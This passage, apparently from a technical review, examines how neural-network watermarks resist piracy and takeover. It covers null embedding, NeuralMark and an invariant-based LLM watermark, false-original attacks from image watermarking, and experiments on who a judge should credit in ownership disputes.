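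This account fits both the collapse at ordinary learning rates and the harmless failure at low ones, but it is an inference from the arithmetic. If it is right, adding a pattern to a finished network causes the damage whether or not the network already has one, so an unmarked model should also resist a rival null embedding. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' description of null embedding as possible only during initial training.

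On this reading, the owner's mark does little to stop a rival from adding another. The owner is protected because null embeddings have to be added early and the judge accepts no other kind of mark. The owner's pattern still matters, since without it they would have nothing to show the judge.

### A change of shape in 2025

Altınay wanted to recover the lost accuracy. The June 2024 thesis became a 2025 conference paper by Altınay, İşler and Erkin, *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking*. They reasoned that a solid square can cover an important part of the picture, such as an animal's head, and that another shape with the same number of pixels might do less harm.

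They tried four patterns. The random pattern scatters its 36 pixels over the whole image, and the peripheral pattern takes pixels from the top and left edges, where photographs rarely show anything important. The circle has the same area as the square but a shorter boundary. The triangle starts with one pixel and adds one more in each row, so its eight rows total 36 pixels.

They also dropped true embedding, because they thought the null test was already reliable and the inverted pattern only complicated training and might reduce accuracy. They stamped copies of a random 10% of the training images and added them to the originals, so the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 50,000 images to 55,000 and each epoch took about 10% longer. The networks had the same layers as those of Li and colleagues and could be trained on a laptop. The figures below are averages over five networks of each kind.

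| Pattern | CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, null test (%) | MNIST, ordinary accuracy (%) | MNIST, null test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmarked) | 82.91 | 12.14 | 99.42 | 95.15 |
| Square | 82.44 | 96.67 | 99.43 | 99.60 |
| Random | 82.61 | 66.48 | 99.44 | 99.17 |
| Peripheral | 82.60 | 99.50 | 99.41 | 99.98 |
| Circular | 83.01 | 95.50 | 99.38 | 99.62 |
| Triangular | 82.79 | 99.44 | 99.43 | 99.99 |

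On CIFAR-10, the square lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point. The triangle lowered it by 0.12 points, and the networks with a circle were slightly more accurate than the unmarked ones. Altınay and colleagues recommend the triangle as the best compromise between accuracy and a strong result on the null test.

The table shows a small improvement. The triangle beat the square by 0.35 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.39 among the five networks with a square. The circle's lead of 0.57 points is more convincing. On MNIST, the shape made no visible difference to ordinary accuracy. The team also did not reproduce the starting accuracy of Li and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 classifiers reached about 88%. The team's own classifiers stayed around 84% even after 100 epochs, which the team attributed to limited hardware.

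The random pattern seems to have failed because its pixels were scattered. If a convolutional layer scans neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels, a solid 6-by-6 square away from the edge disturbs 64 neighbourhoods, while 36 scattered pixels can disturb up to 324. A network can learn to work around one damaged patch more easily than around damage spread across the image, so the method seems to need a compact pattern, or at least one that interferes little with the rest of the image.

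#### The digit readers that passed without a mark

The unmarked MNIST networks averaged 95.15% on the null test, although they had not been trained on any pattern. A typical unmarked network would therefore pass Li and colleagues' 80% threshold. Altınay and colleagues propose a threshold of 99% for this task, but that is less than one standard deviation (4.37 points) above the unmarked networks' average, so some of them might well pass it too.

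True embedding was meant to catch this kind of false positive. If one pattern doesn't change an unmarked digit classifier's answers, the inverted pattern probably won't either, and the classifier will still label a stamped 3 as a 3. The full test requires the inverted pattern to produce the same label for every digit, so the classifier would fail it. Dropping true embedding looks reasonable on CIFAR-10, where unmarked networks scored about as well as guessing, but on MNIST it removes the more informative half of the watermark.

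On CIFAR-10, the networks with a triangle classified 99.44% of stamped photographs correctly but only 82.79% of the plain photographs in the validation set, which they had not trained on. A network can hardly do better on damaged pictures than on clean ones, so the stamped photographs must have come from the training set, where accuracy was above 98%. The published verification procedure does stamp the training data.

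A judge who used new photographs would probably see no more than about 83%. Altınay and colleagues recommend a threshold of 90% for CIFAR-10, so a correctly marked network would fail. The judge would need the owner's training images or a lower threshold. This mattered less for Li and colleagues, because accuracy on even their worst task was 87%, above their threshold of 80%. On a harder task, where a good model is right 70% of the time, a fixed threshold of 80% would make no sense with new images. The judge would do better to compare the model's answer for each stamped image with its answer for the plain one.

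#### The missing piracy test

Altınay and colleagues did not test their new patterns by attacking them with rival ones. Altınay acknowledged in the thesis that it lacks the robustness analysis of the original. He saw no reason to think a new shape would make the mark more vulnerable to piracy, but recommended testing this in later work, along with fine-tuning, transfer learning and compression. The conference paper describes the modified mark as robust against piracy, but it also leaves transfer learning and fine-tuning to future work.

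There is at least one reason to expect a difference. The peripheral pattern always takes the topmost and leftmost pixels, so claimants' patterns differ only in their arrangement of black and white cells. Without true embedding, training doesn't force the network to distinguish one arrangement from another, and it may learn to ignore that strip of the image. A rival could then sign a different string, get different cells for the same strip and pass the null test without further training.

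Researchers could easily test whether this happens by stamping photographs with a few hundred other patterns of the same shape and querying the existing networks. Until someone does, the 2025 results show that null embedding can reduce accuracy less than it did in 2019, but they are not evidence that the newer version prevents ownership piracy.

### Where the barrier ends

The case for null embedding as a defence against piracy therefore still rests mainly on its inventors' experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* found all eleven schemes it tested vulnerable to ownership piracy, but it did not test null embedding. *Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking by Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2021) objects that nobody had yet confirmed the method on large networks such as residual networks, which include the ResNet-18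 used in the 2018 piracy test. The 2025 extension again used small networks.

Three thousand failed attempts are a lot, but they don't prove that the attack is impossible. Cryptographers' claims that a signature is hard to forge usually rest on a mathematical problem that many people have tried to solve for decades. The claim here rests on one training procedure, with a limited set of images and a few choices of learning rate and duration, that failed to find parameters that suit both the photographs and the rival pattern. Such parameters may well exist. A developer who knew both patterns from the start might be able to train them in together, and nobody has shown that an attacker can't find such parameters from a finished model by a method that Li and colleagues did not try.

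Even a perfect barrier would stop only rival marks of the same kind. It would not appear to stop a pirate from training an ordinary set of abstract trigger images into a model with a null embedding, since those images contain no extreme values. The model would then carry two valid marks again. The judge could settle the case for the owner by refusing to hear claims based on any other kind of mark. But that rule would have to be in force before the dispute, and it would exclude honest developers who had marked their models in other ways. The owner could not easily use other evidence either, because a model marked from the start of training has no unmarked version to show.

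The block-wise method in the 2021 paper is also called piracy-resistant. It trains a model on images transformed block by block with a secret key. Its stated goal is only that a piracy attack cannot remove the original mark, which would rule out takeover but not piracy.

Model extraction gets around the barrier in a different way. The copier trains a new network instead of adding to a finished one, so they can include their own null embedding from the first epoch. The owner's mark probably would not transfer, because ordinary query images contain no values of ±2,000 and the new network never learns how to treat them. That would be a takeover, though Li and colleagues could fairly reply that a copier with the means to do this lies outside their assumptions. The mark in *DeepTracer*, which survived extraction, protects against this kind of copier.

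The test also requires the judge to feed numbers straight into the model, which takes less than full access to the parameters but more access than a customer normally gets. An ordinary image file stores colour values between 0 and 255, so a service that accepts only such files cannot receive a pixel of 2,000. A service could also cut off extreme values as a routine precaution, and the stamp would then reach the network in a form it had never been trained on.

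Null embedding is harder to apply to language models. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token lies outside the normal range in the way that 2,000 lies outside the range of colour values. Overwriting part of a sentence usually changes its meaning, so the null condition would often require the model to give the original sentence's answer to a sentence that means something else. A developer could write extreme values into the vectors of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but a judge with ordinary access cannot send those vectors. Most developers of language models also build on a model that somebody else has already trained, when it is too late to add a null embedding.

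## Second marks in model weights and in language models

A mark in the weights avoids some of these difficulties. Reading it doesn't require sending the model strange inputs, so it can work in a language model as well as in an image classifier. Some versions can be added to a model that someone else has already trained, but a pirate can also add a mark at that stage. In the earliest scheme of this kind, a second mark could erase the first.

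### How a new mark erased the old one

Uchida and colleagues used an extra training term to write 256 bits into a layer's 576 averaged weights. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) showed that this term gives marked weights a different statistical distribution from ordinary ones. An attacker can use the difference to detect the mark, work out the length of the message and overwrite it with a new one, without knowing the owner's secret matrix.

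*Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018) had already measured how much a second watermark damages the first in a CIFAR-10 classifier. When the rival message had as many bits as there were weights to hold it, 30.9% of the owner's bits were wrong. When it was three times as long, 51.1% were wrong, which is no better than guessing. The first result would still leave the owner some evidence. If the owner's message had 256 bits, an unmarked model would match 69% of them less than once in a billion tries.

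The loss occurs even though the layer has room for both messages. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports that the layer with 576 averaged weights can hold 1,024 bits without error, so two 256-bit messages would fit if someone trained them in together. The pirate trains only the rival message, and nothing in that training protects the owner's.

A rough calculation shows how the damage adds up. Suppose the owner has shifted the 576 weights by an amount $c$ along each row of the secret matrix, whose entries are random numbers of typical size 1. This contributes about $576c$ to the sum for each bit. The pirate then shifts the same weights by $c'$ along each of 256 new random rows. Any one of these rows has little in common with the owner's, and changes the owner's sum by only about $\sqrt{576}\,c' = 24c'$ in one direction or the other. Together, the 256 rows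 typically change it by

$$\sqrt{256}\times 24c' = 384c'.$$

If the two shifts are equally strong, about 93% of the owner's bits should survive. If the pirate's shift is ten times stronger, its interference is far larger than the owner's signal, and only about 56% should survive. These figures are rough estimates because real training also has to keep the classifier working.

Wang and Kerschbaum gave a similar explanation in a second paper, *RIGA* (2019). They argued that a new random matrix will probably resemble the old one at some bit positions, and proposed using a small neural network as the secret key instead of a matrix. They tested it on models that read digits, classify faces by gender and judge whether food reviews are positive. The attacker had the original training data and knew which layer held the mark. After the attacker wrote 256 or 512 new bits into that layer, the owner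 could still read all 256 original bits correctly.

Wang and Kerschbaum also made the mark harder to detect by training the model against a detector that distinguishes marked weights from unmarked ones. A detector trained on about a thousand marked and a thousand unmarked models recognised marked digit-recognition models with more than 90% accuracy without this step, but rarely more than 60% with it. Guessing would give 50%.

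Their paper lists "ownership piracy" among the requirements for a watermark, meaning that a new mark should not remove an existing one. A model with two readable marks meets this requirement. In Li and colleagues' terms, the requirement protects against takeover but not against piracy.

### A key that selects its own weights

The calculation above assumes that both parties write into the same weights. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) tried to keep the two marks in different weights. Their method, NeuralMark, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, uses the message to choose which weights carry it.

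The owner hashes a secret key $K$, a matrix of random numbers, into a 256-bit string $b$ from which $K$ can't be recovered. The owner then writes out one layer's weights as a list, repeats $b$ until it is as long as the list, and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1, which is about half of them. The owner filters the remaining list with the same string again, for four rounds in the image classifiers.

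A made-up example with 16 weights and 4-bit strings shows the effect. The owner's string is 1100 and the pirate's is 0101.

| | Weights kept after one round | Weights kept after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (1100) | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14 | 1, 2, 9, 10 |
| Pirate (0101) | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 | 4, 8, 12, 16 |
| Shared | 2, 6, 10, 14 | none |

In the second round, the owner applies the string to the eight weights left from the first round and keeps the first, second, fifth and sixth. Because the two parties are now counting along different lists, weights they had in common drop out. If the pirate's string were 1010, however, the parties would still share two of their last four weights. With long random strings, each round should roughly halve the share of the owner's weights that the pirate also selects, to about 6% after four rounds. Yao and colleagues compared the owner's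 string with five rival strings on a real network and found that the overlap fell towards zero as they added rounds.

The remaining steps resemble those of the 2017 scheme. The owner averages the selected weights in groups to get a shorter list $\tilde w$, and trains the network until the signs of the sums $\tilde w K$ match $b$. To check a claim, the judge repeats the filtering, counts the correct bits, and confirms that the claimant's key hashes to the claimed string.

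Yao and colleagues require a match of at least 88.29%, which means 227 of the 256 bits. The chance that a key chosen without regard to the model reaches this is

$$\frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{i=0}^{29}\binom{256}{i} < \frac{1}{2^{128}},$$

or less than 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>. The mark costs little. A training epoch for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 25.19 seconds with it and 23.60 seconds without.

### Overwriting and forging NeuralMark

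For the overwriting test, the attacker took a ResNet-18 marked during training on CIFAR-100 and retrained it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs while writing a rival mark into the same layer. Yao and colleagues varied the learning rate and the factor $\lambda$, which sets how much the rival mark counts in training. The owner had used $\lambda = 1$. For comparison, they attacked the scheme of Uchida and colleagues and two later schemes, GreedyMark and VoteMark. GreedyMark writes into important weights and needs no secret key. VoteMark adds noise to the weights during marking and takes a majority vote over several readings. The table gives the share of the owner's bits that remained correct.

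| Attack | NeuralMark (%) | Uchida and colleagues (%) | GreedyMark (%) | VoteMark (%) | Accuracy of the NeuralMark model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ = 1, learning rate 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 48.82 | 100 | 93.65 |
| $\lambda$ = 100 | 100 | 94.53 | 54.29 | 96.48 | 93.53 |
| $\lambda$ = 1,000 | 100 | 53.90 | 49.60 | 59.37 | 93.09 |
| Learning rate 0.005 | 99.60 | 73.04 | 50.00 | 78.90 | 91.76 |
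| Learning rate 0.01 | 92.18 | 62.10 | 49.60 | 60.15 | 91.58 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 50.78 | 47.26 | 53.12 | 54.29 | 75.20 |

NeuralMark kept every bit even when the rival mark counted a thousand times as much as the owner's had. Raising the learning rate did more harm, probably because it disturbs all the weights in the layer, not just those the pirate selects. At a rate of 0.01, the mark still passed with 236 correct bits, and the model lost about two points of accuracy. At 0.1, the mark was gone, but the model lost 18 points. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues marked the network on CIFAR-10, attacked it while retraining on CIFAR-100, and got much the same result.

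The strict threshold of 227 bits makes the older schemes look weaker than they are. At a learning rate of 0.005, the 2017 mark kept 73.04% of its bits, or 187 of 256. An unmarked model would match that many about 5 times in 10<sup>14</sup>. If the threshold were low enough to accept 187 bits, the same attack would count as piracy rather than takeover.

Extra rounds of filtering can make the result worse, because each round leaves fewer weights to average, which makes each average less stable. At a learning rate of 0.01, the owner's mark kept 92.18% of its bits with four rounds, 94.92% with six and 89.84% with eight. The tests involved one rival mark at a time. Each further mark would change another small share of the layer, and the published results don't show how many the owner's mark could withstand.

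Unlike overwriting, forging does not change the model's weights. The attacker picks a message and looks for a key that makes the unchanged model appear to contain it. This is easy against the 2017 scheme because each row of the key only has to give one sum the correct sign. Yao and colleagues forged marks that matched 100% of their bits under both that scheme and VoteMark, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

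Against NeuralMark, the counterfeit marks matched 48.56% and 49.41%, but the test was much milder. Instead of searching for a key, the team checked ten random marks, which should match about half of their bits. The design is the better argument for resistance. A forger who adjusts the key to correct one bit changes the whole string, which changes both the message to be matched and the weights that carry it. Trial and error would take more than 2<sup>128</sup> attempts on average, if the hash function behaves as cryptographers expect.

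This protection depends on using the same string as both message and filter. Yao and colleagues point out that if claimants could choose the filter separately, a forger could hash any convenient key and then pick weights whose signs already matched the hash. The counterfeit mark would then pass the hash check.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Yao and colleagues marked two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, while adapting them to write short texts from structured data. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers could read all the bits, and the quality of the text hardly changed. On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, the smaller model went from 69.36 to 69.59 and the larger from 68.70 to 67.73. The researchers did not report any attacks on these models.

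### A mark that survives rearrangement

A thief who has a language model's weights can also rearrange them so that the numbers in the file change but the model's answers do not. The owner could then no longer read a mark stored at fixed positions, even though the thief has done no training.

For example, a transformer, the design behind most language models, contains pairs of weight matrices called query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. They affect the model's output only through the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. A thief can take any invertible matrix $B$, replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q B$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (B^{-1})^{\top}$, and the product stays the same:

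$$(W_Q B)\big(W_K (B^{-1})^{\top}\big)^{\top} = W_Q B B^{-1} W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under such changes. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, by a team at Lenovo, bases its watermark on invariants. The method needs no training, so a developer can apply it to a finished model.

The owner first picks $t$ tokens (between 5 and 20 in the tests) and combines their embeddings with the first layer's query and key matrices. An embedding is the row of $d$ numbers that represents a token inside the model. The result is a $t \times d$ matrix $A$, with one row for each token. The published formula for this step gives a single number per token, but the later steps need a whole row, so anyone reproducing the method would have to fill in a step.

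The owner then picks 50 other tokens at random to carry the mark. For each one, the owner shuffles its embedding in a secret order to get a vector $m$, keeps the first $d-t$ numbers and recalculates the last $t$ so that $Am = 0$. With $A$ and $m$ split at the same place, this means

$$A_1 m_1 + A_2 m_2 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_2 = -A_2^{-1}A_1 m_1.$$

The owner shrinks the new numbers by a fixed factor to make them less conspicuous, undoes the shuffle and writes the row back into the model.

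To find the mark in a suspect model, the owner recalculates $A$ from the suspect's weights, undoes the shrinking and checks how close $Am$ is to zero. To judge whether it is close enough, the owner repeats the calculation with many random shuffles and ranks the secret shuffle among them. In one setting, a token counts as a match if the secret shuffle is among the best 20%, and the mark counts as present if at least 30 of the 50 tokens match. A wrong key would match each token with a probability of 0.2, so it would pass about 7 times in 10 billion.

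The team tested the method on Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B, language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The marks were always detectable in the unaltered models, and Llama3-8B's average score on ten benchmarks barely changed. In the version of the scheme meant for a single user, 76% to 100% of the tokens still matched after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, above the 60% required.

These tests concern corruption. The paper also describes two scenarios involving rival claims, but it argues from the design of the mark and reports no measurements for either.

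In the first scenario, the pirate adds a second mark on top of the owner's. The pirate doesn't know which tokens carry the owner's mark and must choose at random, so the effect on that mark should be negligible, according to the paper. If the model has 100,000 tokens and each party marks 50 of them, the chance that they share even one is about 2.5%. The pirate could also disturb the owner's mark by altering a token used to calculate $A$, but the chance of hitting one of those is about 1% at most. This argument doesn't rule out the possibility that the rival mark also verifies.

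In the second scenario, the pirate fabricates a history for the model. The pirate chooses a key, computes backwards from the stolen copy to a slightly different model, and claims that this model is their unmarked original. They then mark it in the usual way, so they can show the judge a supposed original and a matching marked version, as an honest owner would. According to the paper, this story is weak because the fabricated original was derived from the owner's marked model and still contains the owner's mark.

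This is also plausible, since the backwards calculation would change only a small part of the model. But the argument depends on the pirate making no further effort to clean the fabricated original, and the paper does not test how much effort that would take. The owner may also need their original model to read their own mark. A thief may have reordered the embedding dimensions, and the owner undoes this by comparing the suspect model's embeddings with those of the original.

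### Both marks verify

NeuralMark's table of overwriting results omits the figures for the rival mark because, Yao and colleagues report, it always matched 100% of its bits. The attacked models therefore contained two valid marks, except where the learning rate was ruinously high. In the table's 0.01 row, the pirate's mark was stronger, matching 100% of its bits against 92.18% for the owner's mark.

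The team count these attacks as failures because the pirate has not removed the owner's mark. They reason that the owner can submit a version of the model with only the owner's mark, and that the pirate cannot produce one with only the pirate's mark. The Lenovo paper similarly relies on the unmarked original, so in both cases settling the dispute requires more than the marks alone.

*On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tests marks that respond to specially composed images. Fine-tuning marked classifiers at a low learning rate added a second mark of the same type, and both marks then verified at 100%. The paper says the method is meant to make marks survive overwriting, "rather than preventing the embedding of new watermarks in the same model".

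The newer designs still help owners, who at least keep a valid claim under attacks that left only the rival mark readable in the 2017 scheme. But a pirate who follows the NeuralMark procedure also gets a secret set of weights. The hash check can't help the judge choose between the two parties, because it shows only that nobody tailored the string to the model, and both pass it honestly. It doesn't date the marks, so the owner would also need to have registered the key before releasing the model.

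### Evidence without a watermark: Pangu and Qwen

The 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B concerned a resemblance between the two models' weights. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights in each layer's attention matrices vary, which gives four curves across the layers of each model. The curves of Pangu Pro and Qwen-2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had converted the Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network run for each token, and had then trained it further. They also showed that a model the Qwen team is known to have converted this way kept curves much like its predecessor's. Huawei denied copying, and its technical report describes training on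 13 trillion tokens. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that Pangu Pro divides text into tokens differently from the Qwen models, and they could only guess how a copier would have handled the difference.

The correlation is striking, but it is harder to turn into a probability than a match with a randomly drawn key. Yoon and colleagues had only a dozen models to show what unrelated developers produce, and correlations within the Qwen family alone ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. They also had to stretch the shorter curve when two models had different numbers of layers, and smooth curves can correlate well for reasons other than copying, such as similar designs. An accuser who can choose among many statistics after seeing the models may also find one that makes them look alike, much as a claimant can choose a key after the fact. Because correlation is symmetrical, even a perfect match would show only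 that the two models were related, and the judge would need other records to determine which came first.

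## Asking each claimant for an unmarked model

An earlier version of the disputed model could provide such a record. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues argue that a judge can settle a simple piracy case by asking both claimants for a working model with no watermark. The owner has one because they trained the model before marking it. The attacker stole a marked copy, so every version they hold contains the owner's mark.

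The judge would run both trigger sets on each submitted model to see whether it contains either party's mark. The judge would also test whether the model is about as accurate on ordinary images as the disputed model. Without the accuracy test, the attacker could submit an untrained network, which would appear unmarked because it would match the triggers only by chance.

The difference would be obvious with the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Adi and colleagues, because their unmarked network matched few of the trigger images. If a pirate gave the judge the stolen copy as it was before adding the rival mark, that model would match the owner's entire list.

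Lee and colleagues conclude that an attacker has no reason to attempt piracy by itself, and they criticise earlier studies for testing an attack that would fail in court. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), which deals with watermarks in training data, however, calls a similar stalemate legally ambiguous because, without a cryptographic timestamp, the owner cannot prove that their mark came first.

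### False originals in image watermarking

The idea comes from image and video watermarking, where a judge can ask each side for the unmarked original. In *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998) attacked the schemes of the time with counterfeit marks and showed that watermarks alone could not always settle who owned a picture. In one version, the attacker also produces a false original.

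Some of these schemes added a faint pattern of random noise to the picture. To find the mark, the owner subtracted the original from the disputed picture and checked whether the remainder resembled the pattern. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja (1998), in *Digital Image Watermarking*, explain how an attacker can exploit this. If $x$ is the original and $m$ is the owner's mark, the published picture is $y = x + m$. The attacker invents a pattern $r$ and subtracts it from the published picture:

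$$f = y - r = x + m - r.$$

The attacker then presents $f$ as the original and $r$ as their mark. The claim looks sound because adding $r$ to $f$ gives exactly the published picture.

A judge might try to expose the fraud by looking for each party's mark in the other party's original. But subtracting either original from the other leaves

$$x - f = r - m \qquad\text{and}\qquad f - x = m - r.$$

The first remainder contains the attacker's pattern, $r$, and the second contains the owner's. Suppose each pattern consists of 1,000 random numbers of typical size 1. To compare the first remainder with $r$, the judge multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives about 1,000. An unrelated pattern would typically give about 45, positive or negative. The attacker's mark therefore appears in the owner's real original, even though the attacker has never seen that picture.

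Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2003) explain in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* why the cross-check should work when such tricks are impossible. If one claimant made their "original" from the other's marked work, and the mark is hard to remove, that "original" should still contain it. The real original should not contain the cheat's mark. For two claimants, A and B, the check has four possible results.

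| | B's mark is absent from A's original | B's mark is present in A's original |
|---|---|---|
| **A's mark is present in B's original** | A's version came first | Deadlock |
| **A's mark is absent from B's original** | No evidence of order | B's version came first |

In a simple piracy case where A is the owner, the result is in the top left cell. The backwards calculation moves the result to the top right, where the two sides have equal evidence. An attacker who can remove the owner's mark moves the result to the bottom left, because neither original then contains the other party's mark.

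The subtraction trick doesn't work directly against a trigger set, because the judge reads that mark by sending inputs to a model and comparing the answers with a list, and a false original cannot change the result. If a pirate trains random labels into a stolen copy, the owner's unmarked model should match them only by chance. But an attacker might find counterfeit trigger inputs that also work on the unmarked model, and the Lenovo team's watermark for language models is exposed to its own version of the invented history. The judge therefore has to test the owner's submission for the rival mark rather than assume it is clean.

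Designers of image watermarks tried to prevent the backwards calculation by making the mark depend on a hash of the original picture. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003) report in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* that Craver and colleagues proposed two such schemes and other researchers broke both. At least one attack did not require breaking the hash function. If a detector wrongly finds a mark once in a million tries, an attacker can generate about a million candidates and keep one that the detector accepts. Li and Memon (2007), in *Practical Security of Non-Invertiblewatermarking Schemes*, credit a 2004 scheme with the first stand-alone proof of security against this kind of attack, but add that its constraints need further analysis before practical use.

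### Which version the judge should accept

Lee and colleagues' argument assumes that an unmarked version exists. In their scenario, the owner trains a model and then marks it, but their general recipe trains a network on ordinary and trigger images together, which need not produce an unmarked model. A mark trained in from the start, such as a null embedding, has the same drawback. Owners who mark a finished network would have an unmarked version, but in Adi and colleagues' experiments such marks survived fine-tuning less well than marks trained in from the start.

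An owner without an unmarked version could train one afterwards with the same data, but this would be very expensive for a large language model. Lacking an unmarked version is less common with language models, though, because several of their watermarking methods alter a finished model. An owner who uses the method of Hong and colleagues or that of the Lenovo team already has an unmarked version and only needs to keep the file.

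Ratakonda and colleagues offer a simpler solution that does not require the unmarked original. The owner can present a copy with their own mark, provided that nobody else can show that it also contains another claimant's mark. They call this copy a pseudo-original. If nobody can remove the owner's mark, the attacker cannot produce an equivalent copy, because everything they make from the stolen picture will still contain the owner's mark.

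The same test works for models. An owner who marked a classifier from the first epoch can submit that classifier, and the judge can check that the pirate's triggers fail on it. The pirate then has to submit a model without the owner's mark. Yao and colleagues used this reasoning to count piracy attacks on NeuralMark as failures.

Often the owner has already published a copy without the pirate's mark. *An Efficient Authorship Protection Scheme for Shared Multimedia Content* (2013) describes an attacker who downloads a marked picture, adds a second mark and publishes it again. The original author's published copy lacks the attacker's mark, and the scheme treats this as sufficient evidence against the attacker. Similarly, if a developer publishes a language model's parameters, anyone who downloaded them could give the judge a copy without the pirate's mark.

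Using a published copy also avoids a risk in Lee and colleagues' test, where the owner has to trust the judge with an unmarked model that would be hard to trace if it leaked. Adelsbach and Sadeghi raise a related criticism of earlier image schemes, in which the judge usually learns the secret key and the mark, sometimes gets the original too, and could use them to make copies without the mark. They propose a zero-knowledge protocol that lets the owner prove the mark is present without revealing it. A model's owner could instead let the judge query the unmarked version through an interface, but the judge would then have to trust that the right model was answering.

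#### A model from somewhere else

Taken literally, the test also has a flaw that neither side's watermark can fix. Lee and colleagues ask for a model that works about as well as the disputed one and contains no watermark, but they do not require it to be related to the disputed model. A pirate could submit an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, either trained from scratch or downloaded from somebody else. If the disputed model is a specialised language model built on a public base model, the pirate could fine-tune the same base model on other data until its scores were close enough.

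The judge therefore needs evidence that the disputed model descends from the submitted one. If the pirate copied the owner's parameters and trained them a little further, most should still be close to the owner's. By contrast, two networks trained separately from different random starting values usually have very different parameters. In image watermarking, the detector provided some evidence of this kind. Adelsbach and Sadeghi explain that finding a mark by subtracting the claimed original from the disputed picture suggests that the two are closely related.

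Even a related, unmarked model does not prove who made it. Lee and colleagues suggest that an attacker might steal a model by breaking into the owner's server or with help from an insider. An insider who can copy the marked version may be able to copy the unmarked one too. The thief could then add a rival mark to a copy of the unmarked version and submit both versions, as an honest owner would. If the owner had not kept the unmarked version, the thief would have better evidence than the owner.

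A claimant can also win without having made the model, which Adelsbach and Sadeghi call the conclusiveness problem. Someone who stole the unmarked version would beat someone who stole the marked one, and the loser could then refuse to pay compensation by arguing that the winner was also a thief. The cross-check compares only the versions put before the judge, so it cannot identify a maker who has not joined the case.

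### An attacker who can remove the mark

Lee and colleagues anticipate the objection that an attacker might remove the owner's mark and submit the result as the unmarked original. They reply that an attacker who could do this would have used the cleaned model for their service from the start, so the owner would have found no mark and there would have been no dispute.

The reply is reasonable about motives, since somebody who only wants to run a stolen model has little to gain from adding a second mark if they can remove the first. But it assumes that the attacker could remove the first mark before the service began, and that only a watermark can start a dispute.

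An attacker who cannot remove the mark at first could learn to do so later. The owner might detect the mark in a public service in March and bring a case in June, by which time the attacker may have found a better removal method. Lee and colleagues list several recent removal attacks that they had not tested. Once the judge asks for an unmarked model, the attacker knows exactly what to produce, and the judge, unlike a customer, needs to see the cleaned model only once.

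The two uses may also require different levels of accuracy. Suppose the stolen classifier is right 93% of the time and the cleaned version is right 89% of the time. The attacker might prefer to sell the more accurate model and keep the cleaned one for court. This works only if the judge considers their accuracy comparable. Lee and colleagues allow an attacker to lose up to five percentage points of accuracy in their experiments, so the cleaned model would pass by that standard.

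Disputes can also start without a watermark. In the Llama3-V case, shared mistakes in reading ancient characters drew attention to the copying. An attacker who had removed a mark could still be accused because of such similarities, and a watermark of their own would then help them. A more aggressive attacker might start the dispute by accusing the owner of copying and demanding that the owner withdraw the model.

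Lee and colleagues' results also weaken the assumption that attackers usually can't remove the mark. They fine-tuned marked classifiers for ten epochs on half of the test images and some images from other collections. In 19 of 55 cases, this brought the owner's trigger-set accuracy below 10% without lowering ordinary accuracy by more than five points. Trigger-set accuracy fell below 80% in 36 cases. An attacker with one of the 19 cleaned models could give the judge a model that looked much like an unmarked original.

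The argument therefore works only against pirates who cannot remove the owner's mark. Lee and colleagues accept this in practice. They recommend that researchers stop testing piracy alone and test attempted takeovers, in which an attacker first removes the owner's mark and then adds a rival one.

### Fifty-five attempts at takeover

The team produced 55 marked models by applying eleven marking schemes to classifiers for five image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), German traffic signs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For most schemes, they used a small network for the digits, a 56-layer ResNet for the traffic signs and both CIFAR datasets, and a more modern network for TinyImageNet.

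To weaken the owner's mark, the attacker used model extraction, training a new network of the same design on the original model's answers to a set of queries. The queries were half of the test set and some images from unrelated collections, such as pictures of clothing for the digit reader. They did not include the owner's trigger images, so the new network was unlikely to learn the secret answers.

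The attacker then fine-tuned the new network on similar images with a rival trigger set mixed in. Every attack used the same kind of rival mark, which assigns images unrelated to the task to a single class. This gave the attacker an advantage, because that scheme survived fine-tuning best in Lee and colleagues' other tests. Boenisch had already noted that a second mark need not follow the owner's scheme.

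The rival mark dominated in 24 of the 55 models, meaning its trigger-set accuracy was at least 20 points higher than the owner's. In 21 of those 24, the lead was at least 60 points. The team did not count models that had lost more than five points of ordinary accuracy. The table shows some of the results, and its last column uses an 80% threshold.

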